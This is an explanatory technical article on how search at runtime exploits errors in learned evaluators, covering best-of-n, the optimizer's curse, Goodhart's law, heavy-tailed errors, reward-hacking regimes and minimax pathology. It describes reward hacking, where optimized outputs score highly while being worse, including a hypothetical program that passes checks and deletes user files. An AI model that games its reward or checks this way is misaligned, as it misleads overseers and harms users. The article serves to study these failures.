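# How search at runtime exploits errors in learned evaluators

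## Learned evaluators, runtime search and amortized policies

In many AI systems, one model proposes candidate outputs and a second model scores them so that the system can keep the best. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built a simple system of this kind at OpenAI. For each grade-school arithmetic problem, a language model wrote 100 solutions, a second model estimated the probability that each was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. This helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. But when the researchers let a 6-billion-parameter model write more solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then started to fall, even though adding solutions can never lower the top score. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the second model happens to score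 highly, which a large enough search turns up.

The second model is a *learned evaluator*, which is trained to score candidate outputs, moves or plans. Its score is the *proxy score*, and the quality it should measure is the *true score*. Experiments often use a larger reward model's score in place of the true score and call it the *gold score*. *Runtime search* generates candidates and compares them by proxy score at the time of decision. The main alternative is an *amortized policy*, a network that maps an input directly to an output because the optimization happened during training.

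### How evaluators learn, and where they err

A value network estimates how a game will end from a given position. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained one for the Go program AlphaGo on positions paired with final results, reducing the squared error of its predictions. They first used complete human games. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorized games, and its error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on new positions. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game, and the gap almost vanished, with an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. The network still learned how games end when AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides, which can differ from how they would end under perfect play.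 The team used self-play results as a substitute because nobody can compute perfect play for Go.

Reward models score the responses of a language model, usually on the basis of human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to a prompt $x$ and pick one. The modeller assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores,

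$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}},$$

and training then looks for the scoring function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most likely. The labels are noisy. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, while the formula treats them as if they all shared one scale of quality, and ignoring those differences can bias the scores.

A verifier estimates whether a solution is correct. To train theirs, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. Some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, so the verifier learned from a certain share of false positives. With small training sets the verifier brought no benefit at all, which the researchers put down to overfitting to the correct answers before it could pick up more general properties of correct reasoning.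 They also found that a verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, and suspected that it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. (Programs that check an answer mechanically, such as a test suite for code, sometimes go by the name of verifier too. They are not learned, and their failures are mostly of another sort: a narrow check can pass an answer that is bad in ways it does not cover.)

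Limited data and noisy labels matter even without search, but search also produces candidates unlike the training data. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the same pool of responses as the training set. Liu and colleagues point out that a system optimizing against the scores may produce responses that were rare or absent in that pool, and held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee that the reward model scores those reliably. Typical symptoms are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

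### Forms of runtime search

The arithmetic system used *best-of-n* with $n = 100$. This method draws $n$ candidates from a *reference policy*, here the unmodified language model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising $n$ raises the *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the procedure favours high proxy scores. The reference policy could still have written the chosen candidate on its own, though perhaps very rarely.

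*Tree search* looks several moves ahead. In AlphaGo, each simulation starts at the current position and follows one path through a tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of its average evaluation so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves to which the policy network assigns a higher probability and shrinks as the move is visited more often. At the edge of the tree, the simulation adds a new position, evaluates it, and updates the average for every move on the path. The evaluation combines the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game, a blend that Silver, Huang and colleagues found worked better than either one alone. After many simulations, the program plays the most visited move. Each decision therefore depends on many of the evaluator's scores, and the search averages them as well as selecting among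 them.

*Planning over action sequences* is common in robotics. A planner proposes sequences of actions, uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the outcome of each, scores the predictions with a reward or value function, and improves the sequences over several rounds. The robot usually carries out only the beginning of the best plan before planning again. Actions such as joint torques are continuous, so a planner can also use the gradient of the score to adjust them in the direction that raises it. Unless the designer adds a limit, the planner can then choose actions outside the range that a sensible reference policy might propose.

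### Direct and amortized optimization

All of these procedures solve a new optimization problem for each input. The alternative is to train a model to predict the solutions. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the word "amortized" to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, where it means spreading the computation used for optimization over many problems. In one of his examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a conventional optimizer starting from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the same solution quality.

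Beren Millidge brought the distinction into discussions of AI safety with a 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. In his terms, a *direct* optimizer computes a solution for the situation it faces, as a chess program does when it searches for a move, while an *amortized* optimizer learns a mapping from inputs to solutions and then applies it. He wanted to clarify questions such as whether agents trained by reinforcement learning directly optimize for reward, and he suggested that amortized systems were likely to be safer.

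The formulas in the original post were confusing, and commenters raised several complaints. An early version maximized a loss, which would select the worst solution. The symbol $\theta$ stood for the solutions themselves, yet it also labelled the result of an optimization over a different set of parameters, $\phi$. The formula for direct optimization came from variational inference and compared a distribution over $\theta$ with a joint distribution over $\theta$ and the data. That last point is less serious than it looks, since replacing the joint distribution with the posterior changes the quantity only by a constant and leaves the best $\theta$ where it was. But the formula was an odd fit for a concept that the text explained through planning and tree search. One commenter proposed a cleaner pair. Written for an evaluator $\hat r$ whose score the system should maximize, direct optimization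 is

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_{y \in C(x)} \hat r(x, y),$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of candidates the search can reach for this input, which grows with the computation available. Amortized optimization is

$$\hat y(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim D}\,\big[L(y, f_\phi(x))\big],$$

where $D$ is a dataset of inputs paired with good solutions and the loss $L$ measures how far the network's output falls from the solution on record. In the direct case the maximization runs over outputs, anew for each input. In the amortized case the minimization runs over the network's parameters, once, across the whole dataset, and $\hat r$ appears nowhere.

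The absence of $\hat r$ depends on how the policy was trained, though. Amos separates two ways of fitting an amortized model. One is regression onto known solutions, as in the formula above; in robotics this goes by the name of behavioural cloning. The other adjusts the parameters so that the model's own outputs do well on the objective, which for an evaluator means

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat r(x, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

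Reinforcement learning against a reward model is amortized. The trained policy doesn't use the evaluator when it runs, but the evaluator's scores, including its mistakes, shaped the policy's parameters. Another commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* noted that this allows direct and amortized optimization to be compared using the same reward model. The direct method samples many answers and keeps the best, while the amortized method trains the language model on the reward so that one answer is enough. This training doesn't exactly fit Millidge's definition of amortized optimization, because he had supervised learning on a dataset in mind. To address this, the commenter suggested fine-tuning the model on the best answers collected from the sampling procedure.

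### Hybrids

Most strong systems combine runtime search with an amortized policy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which has a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Tree search uses the probabilities to decide where to look and the estimate to judge the positions it reaches. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search visited most, and its estimate towards the actual result of the game. The search chooses better moves than the policy would alone, so this training improves the policy, which then guides the next search better. This made AlphaZero very selective. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine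 it beat. The policy can also be strong without search. AlphaGo's policy network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Language models that reason in a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before answering, are harder to classify. Each word comes from one pass through a fixed network, which is amortized computation. But the words feed into later passes, so the model can write down an approach, run into a contradiction and try something else. In 2022, Millidge described step-by-step prompting as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". Developers have since trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, as Liu and colleagues recount. Such a model may have no separate evaluator to exploit at runtime, since any assessment of the attempts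 happens in the same weights that write them. A developer can still add one by sampling many chains of thought and letting a verifier choose among them. Whether a network can also search within a single pass is disputed. Millidge thought the fixed depth of current networks made this difficult, and a commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs.

### Measuring the shift, and Goodhart's law

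To compare how far search and training move outputs away from the reference policy, researchers usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output of the new procedure, they divide its probability under that procedure by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new procedure's outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. If a procedure kept only the outputs in some 1% of the reference policy's distribution, each would become 100 times as likely as before, and the divergence would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence grows about as fast as the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy from drifting too far from the reference policy.

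Moving away from the reference policy is the point of optimizing, and at first it tends to raise both scores. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. It is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

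- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise, and no inexact measure escapes this.
- *Extremal*: very high proxy values occur in unusual circumstances, where the relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated without the one producing the other, so pushing up the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
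- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the fact that someone is selecting on the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a causal example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then yields longer answers that are no better. (The paper also uses "causal" for selection, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions.) Cobbe and colleagues called the wrong solutions that scored highest in their larger searches "adversarial", but no agent was trying to get them past the verifier. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, these solutions look regressional or extremal, and ordinary search over an imperfect score is enough to produce them.

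It is an open question whether runtime search exploits an evaluator's errors more than an amortized policy does. A policy trained only on human demonstrations has had no contact with the evaluator and cannot have learned its errors, so comparing it with search on this point reveals little. But a policy trained at length to maximize the evaluator's score may have undergone far more selection on that score than best-of-4 sampling applies. Informative comparisons give both methods the same evaluator and reference policy, then measure how the true score changes as each optimizes the evaluator's score more strongly.

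## Why picking the highest score favours overrated candidates

A candidate's proxy score is its true value plus whatever error the evaluator makes on it:

$$U = V + X.$$

A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so a search that keeps the highest score selects for both true value $V$ and evaluator error $X$. If the extreme scores come mostly from $V$, more search finds better candidates, but if they come mostly from $X$, it finds candidates that are more overrated.

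### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the recommended option is on average worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours those that happen to be too high.

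The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$U_w - V_w \;\ge\; U_w - V_b \;\ge\; U_b - V_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one because no option scores higher than $w$. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages to zero over them. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winner is overrated, therefore averages at least zero, and its average is strictly positive if the errors sometimes put an option other than $b$ on top.

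Smith and Winkler also worked out how large the effect is. With three options that are all worth exactly zero, and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The curse weakens when the options really differ, since the best one then wins more often and its own estimate is unbiased. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the right one 73% of the time and overestimates the choice by 0.54. (That number comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article had 0.22, owing to a mistake in the simulation.)

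Errors that the options share do less damage. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors are always equal, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single option, and picking the highest score no longer favours overrated options. In best-of-n, only errors that differ between answers affect the choice, so a reward model can overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount without changing which one is picked.

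The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the highest estimate can be sensible, but taking that estimate at face value is too optimistic. In 2007, he and two co-authors described the same bias in decision trees, where an analyst takes the best-looking option at each branch and then averages over the branches, so the average is too optimistic as well. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where a contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

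Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected before making it. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions for this. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction pulls them towards the average in the same proportion, so the winner stays the same. But suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 1 while another scores 4 with an error variance of 9. The corrected values are then 1.5 and 0.4, so ranking by raw score picks the candidate with the lower corrected value. An evaluator that is much noisier on some candidates than on others can therefore make search choose a worse candidate, as well as overestimate the one it chooses.

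### Noise alone disappoints, and broken candidates do harm

In the simplest case, the true value $V$ and the error $X$ of the reference policy's outputs are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because $V$ and $X$ have identical distributions, each contributes $u/2$ on average to a score of $u$. (In general, the true value's share is $\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X))$.) The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the highest of ten scores averages $1.54 \times \sqrt 2$, or about 2.2, and the candidate with that score has an average true value of about 1.1. The highest score averages about 3.5 among 100 candidates and about 4.6 among 1,000, and the candidate's true value is again half its score on average.

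As $n$ grows, the selected candidate's score overstates its true value by a larger margin, but the true value also rises. If learned evaluators had no other problem, more search would at worst waste computation.

Now replace one candidate in every thousand with a broken one, which scores 10 and is worth −5. It might be a program that passes the evaluator's superficial checks and deletes the user's files. Practically no ordinary candidate scores as high as 10, so a broken candidate wins whenever the sample contains one. Writing $t_n$ for the winner's expected true value in the noise-only case, the new expectation is

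$$0.999^n \, t_n - 5\,(1 - 0.999^n).$$

| Candidates | Score, noise only | True value, noise only | Score, with broken candidates | True value, with broken candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 3.51 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −2.32 |

The true value peaks near $n = 43$. Beyond roughly 350 candidates, the search does worse than picking a single candidate at random, and at 1,000 the winner has a 63% chance of being broken. The proxy score rises throughout, so you can't tell from the scores alone when the search started to do harm.

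An ordinary accuracy test would reveal little about the broken candidates. On random pairs, the noisy evaluator prefers the better candidate 75% of the time without broken candidates and 74.85% of the time with them.

The example is artificial because it simply assumes that some bad candidates have high scores. Learned evaluators can also give bad candidates high scores when their errors grow on unfamiliar inputs. Heavy-tailed errors can also make a search fail, in a somewhat different way.

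### Errors that grow away from the training data

Suppose an evaluator is accurate on outputs like those in its training data and erratic on strange ones. If its errors on strange outputs vary widely, most of its largest overestimates will be of strange outputs, even if it doesn't overrate them on average. A large enough search will find these overrated outputs. This does harm when the outputs are bad, which is probably the typical case, since most strange programs don't run and most strange proofs are wrong.

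Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this. They let the error be Gaussian and unbiased at every level of true value, but with a standard deviation $\sigma(v)$ that depends on the true value $v$. As $n$ grows without limit, the true value of the best-of-n winner tends to whichever $v$ has the largest $\sigma(v)$. If the evaluator is noisiest on bad outputs, best-of-n ends up below random choice. The reason is visible in the probability density that an output worth $v$ gets a score of $s$, which is proportional to

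$$\frac{1}{\sigma(v)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma(v)^2}\right).$$

In the exponent, the spread of the errors multiplies a term in $s^2$, while the true value enters only through a term in $s$, so the spread must outweigh the true value at a high enough score. In the team's simulations, where worse outputs got noisier scores, best-of-n performance rose and then fell within 512 candidates in four of six settings. One of the evaluators that failed this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

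For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, all Gaussian. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$, a second sample helps. If also $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, accuracy eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at about $n^\star$ samples, where

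$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

This is a rough scale and not the exact peak, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to the spread. With the means one unit apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when $\sigma_w = 1.5$, about 3,000 when $\sigma_w = 1.25$, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ when $\sigma_w = 1.1$, which no one will ever reach. So accuracy can "eventually" collapse, but only at sample counts too large to matter in practice. Determining whether the collapse matters takes a fairly precise measurement of how widely the scores of wrong answers vary.

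With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of samples rises, because one correct answer in the pool is enough. Yano and colleagues find that with overlapping Gaussian scores, this chance shrinks only at a roughly polynomial rate, even in the favourable case where correct answers have the wider spread.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, for an error $X$, $e^{ax}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $a > 0$. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are examples.

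The tail of the error distribution determines how much a candidate's true value helps it reach a high score. Under standard Gaussian errors, a candidate worth 1 is about 110 times as likely to score above 5 as a candidate worth 0, because it needs an error of only 4. With errors whose tail falls as $x^{-3}$, the same advantage makes a candidate 1.37 times as likely to score above 10 and only 1.003 times as likely to score above 1,000. The candidates that score above 1,000 are just the ones with enormous errors, and their true values look like those of the other candidates.

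Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a search that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold $t$, which is close to what best-of-n does, since its winner typically comes from about the top $1/n$ of scores. They assume that:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean
- $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed: when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is nearly always because one of them is
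- the tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by a factor that grows faster than $t$

Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, the accepted outputs are exactly as good as random draws from the reference policy, whatever their scores. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove a converse. If the errors are independent of $V$, their tail falls faster than any exponential, and $V$ has no upper bound, then the expected true value of the accepted outputs grows without bound.

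Real measures of quality usually have an upper limit, such as a correct answer or a full set of passed tests. Gui and colleagues cover this case for independent errors. With Gaussian errors, the quality of the candidate chosen by best-of-n approaches the best possible value as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so if any amount of search beats random choice, some finite $n$ works best.

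The return takes few candidates when the tails are very heavy and many when they are mild. One set of simulations used Student-$t$ errors, a family of power-law distributions in which fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail. Best-of-n peaked and declined within 512 candidates at 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still improving at 30.

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true value make the search useless, but they don't push the result below the average. That happens only if the error depends on the true value, as it does with the broken candidates. The errors in that example don't need to be heavy-tailed, because no score has to be much above 10.

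The title theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* concerns reinforcement learning, where developers rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy score has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a policy whose mean proxy score exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference is below $\varepsilon$. The construction moves a small probability $c/t$ onto outputs that score above $t$. That raises the mean score by at least about $c$, and it costs at most roughly

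$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

nats. For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases. If one output in a billion scores above 1,000, say, a policy can produce such outputs one time in a thousand, gain more than one point of mean score, and pay about 0.013 nats. When true value is light-tailed, a divergence this small leaves its mean nearly unchanged. The penalty therefore permits a policy that scores extremely well and is no better than the reference. The theorem says only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move far from the reference, with an outcome that depends on the details.

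Best-of-n can't exploit this loophole as much, because it has to draw enough samples to find a tiny set of outputs before it can concentrate on them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a limit on best-of-n's proxy score that grows only as a power of $\ln n$, for tails that fall off at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$. This excludes power-law tails, for which the highest score grows as a power of $n$. The limit applies only to the proxy score, so it doesn't show that the winner is any good.

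The evidence so far suggests that actual reward models do not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave similar results on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling gives little information about outputs rarer than one in several thousand, the team also ran an optimizer that edits text to raise its score. The best result was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of over 13 nats from that model, for a gain of about 0.02 in mean reward.

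But in experiments, optimizing against learned reward models lowers the true score. Independent, light-tailed errors can't cause that, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent: features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. They give an example to show that it isn't enough for errors to be unbiased. Let the true value $V$ be standard normal, and let the evaluator be exact except when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The noise averages zero at every level of $V$, yet an output with a very high score is nearly always a mediocre one that the evaluator overrated. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the better mediocre outputs need a smaller error to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since the expected true value would grow without bound if the noise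 were independent of $V$.

### How often the curve can turn

All of these cases fit into one formula. Let $u$ be an output's rank by proxy score within the reference policy's distribution, so that $u = 0.9$ means it outscores 90% of outputs, and let $q(u)$ be the average true value at that rank. The winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as $n$ grows. Best-of-n therefore has an expected true value of

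$$g(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

At $n = 64$, the highest-scoring candidate already comes from the top 1% of proxy scores nearly half the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squashing the proxy score without changing that order doesn't affect which candidate is picked.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask what shapes the expected true score can take as selection pressure rises. Their theorem covers any family of procedures with a pressure parameter $\theta$, such as $n$, where $p_\theta(u)$ is the density of the chosen output's rank. It has three conditions:

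- For $\theta_2 > \theta_1$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(u)/p_{\theta_1}(u)$ rises strictly with $u$, so more pressure always shifts weight towards higher ranks.
- The derivative $\partial_\theta \ln p_\theta(u)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in $u$.
- The true reward is bounded (and, after adding a constant if necessary, not negative).

Under these conditions, the expected true score either moves in one direction or changes direction once. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, since its density ratio is $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2 - n_1}$ and the derivative of its log density with respect to $n$ is $1/n + \ln u$.

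The theorem as stated is too strong. In one counterexample that satisfies every condition, the true value is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n rises from 0.40 at $n = 1$ to 0.61 at $n = 3$, falls to about 0.05 at $n = 45$, and then climbs back to 0.63 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it has two turning points. The error is in the proof, which applies a classical result to a function that changes with $\theta$, although that result is about averaging a fixed function over a changing distribution.

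Gui and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n, the true score $g(n)$ never has more turning points than $q(u)$, the true value as a function of proxy rank. If $q$ turns at most once, $g$ therefore does too. If $q$'s one turn is a peak, a developer can find the best $n$ by increasing it until the true score first stops rising. If it is a trough, this rule can stop too early, because the true score may fall at first and recover only at large $n$. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on there being a single peak. An evaluator that is informative up to some level and misleading above it would produce such a peak, but a real evaluator may have more than one such level.

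With at most one turn there are four regimes, and Khalaf and colleagues name them all:

| Regime | True score at first | True score later | An evaluator that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | Errors are independent Gaussian noise |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | Useful on most outputs, fooled by a few at the top |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | Misleading on most outputs, but right about the very best |
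| Immediate decline | falls | falls | Prefers worse outputs throughout |

The name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" overstates the theorem, which allows the true score to improve monotonically. The Gaussian example shows that this can happen even with an imperfect evaluator. The corrected theorem rules out a true score that turns repeatedly when $q$ turns only once.

The two ends of the curve depend on different properties of the evaluator. Going from one sample to two changes the expected true score by exactly twice the covariance between true value and proxy rank, so the first step helps whenever the evaluator ranks outputs better than chance overall. At large $n$, the result depends only on the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that if two evaluators agree everywhere except in the top fraction $\delta$, their best-of-n results differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range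 of true values. A defect in the top thousandth can thus change the result by at most 1% of that range at $n = 10$, and its full effect appears only when $n$ reaches the thousands. Testing with ten samples can therefore miss defects that greatly affect the result when the system is deployed with a thousand.

Gui and colleagues tested how common such defects are in 13 learned reward models, using five public sets of problems and 32 responses to each problem. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and problem set, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen six percentage points by 32. With three others, choosing by score did harm from the second sample on. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the team's own measure of the top ranks, so standard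 tests miss fewer of these defects in practice than they could in theory. With only 32 responses per problem, though, a defect as rare as the one-in-a-thousand broken candidates would hardly have shown up.

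## Game-tree search over a value network

Best-of-n selects once from one pool of candidates, whereas a chess or Go program that looks ahead selects at every position in its tree. At its own turns, the program picks the move that looks best for it, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will pick the move that looks worst for the program. An error in the value network therefore passes through many rounds of selection before it can change the program's move. Selection at the program's own turns favours overrated positions, while selection at the opponent's turns tends to remove them.

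### Minimax

Minimax searches to a fixed depth, scores the positions there with an evaluator $\hat v$, and works back to the current position. From the program's point of view, a position $s$ has the value

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \hat v(s) & \text{at the edge of the tree} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the actual result replaces the estimate.

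Taking the maximum over moves amplifies the evaluator's overestimates, as best-of-n does. If all 30 of the program's moves are bad and the evaluator has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each as good, the chance that at least one looks good is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%.

Searching one move further brings in the opponent's replies. A bad move then looks good only if every reply to it looks good for the program, so the evaluator has to misjudge every reply that refutes the move. If each bad move has two refutations among 30 replies, and the evaluator errs 1% of the time in either direction, the search rates at least one bad move as good only 0.2% of the time. With a single refutation per move, the figure is 20%, which is little better than with the shallower search. Taking the minimum over replies can also make a good move look bad. If a move is good against all 30 replies, one misjudged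 reply is enough to do this, and it happens 26% of the time.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If the evaluator misjudges all the bad positions together because they share a feature it gets wrong, the search wrongly rates a move as good about 1% of the time in each case. Taking the maximum then adds no errors, and considering the opponent's replies removes none.

### When deeper search decides worse

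When researchers first tried to explain why looking ahead helps, they were surprised to find that minimax made evaluation errors worse in the mathematical models of the time, as *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) recounts. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) reports that in a model where every position is either won or lost, the error at the root tends towards 0.5 as the search gets deeper, which is no better than tossing a coin. Researchers call this effect *game-tree pathology*.

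*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares two artificial games. In a *P-game*, each square of a board is randomly assigned a win or a loss. The players take turns cutting the board into $b$ strips and keeping one, until a single square remains and its value decides the game. An *N-game* has the same moves, but the result on each square depends on a sum of random numbers, one for each move leading to it, so squares reached by mostly the same moves tend to hold the same result. In both games the evaluator measures the share of remaining squares that favour the player who has just moved.

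Nau had minimax choose between a winning and a losing move, so guessing would be right half the time. With five options per move and seven moves left, it chose correctly at these rates:

| Search depth | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In P-games, deeper search made decisions steadily worse until the search came within one move of the end of the game. At that point, counting squares is enough to tell a won position from a lost one.

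Nau also proved a theorem about when this happens. It assumes that the game doesn't end within the search and that every position has a probability of at least $c$ of getting the evaluator's highest possible score. It also assumes that knowing the scores of other positions at the same depth can't lower this probability by more than a factor $p$. If $c/p$ exceeds a threshold $w(b)$, where $b$ is the number of options per move, the chance that all moves tie at the highest score approaches 1 as the search deepens, and the program ends up choosing at random. The threshold solves $w = (1-w)^b$, which gives 0.38 for two options, 0.25 for five and 0.08 for 30.

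The threshold comes from alternating layers of maximums and minimums. Suppose each position at the edge of the tree has the top score with probability $x$, independently of the others. A layer that takes the maximum raises this probability to $1-(1-x)^b$, and a layer that takes the minimum lowers it to $\left(1-(1-x)^b\right)^b$. With 30 options per move, 10% becomes 27% after one pair of layers and 99.8% after two, while 5% becomes 0.07% and then practically zero. So if the probability is above the threshold after both good and bad moves, deep search gives them all the same score.

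Real games mostly escape, and researchers have proposed several reasons:

- Neighbouring positions resemble each other. A strong position in chess usually has strong successors, as in N-games, so the independence that the theorem needs is missing.
- Games can end early. Nau reports a result by Judea Pearl that, in one class of games, the evaluator's error has to fall by more than half with each extra move of depth to avoid pathology. When Pearl let these games end at random points along the way, the pathology disappeared.
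- Evaluators may be more accurate deeper in the tree. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, found that this is sufficient by itself.
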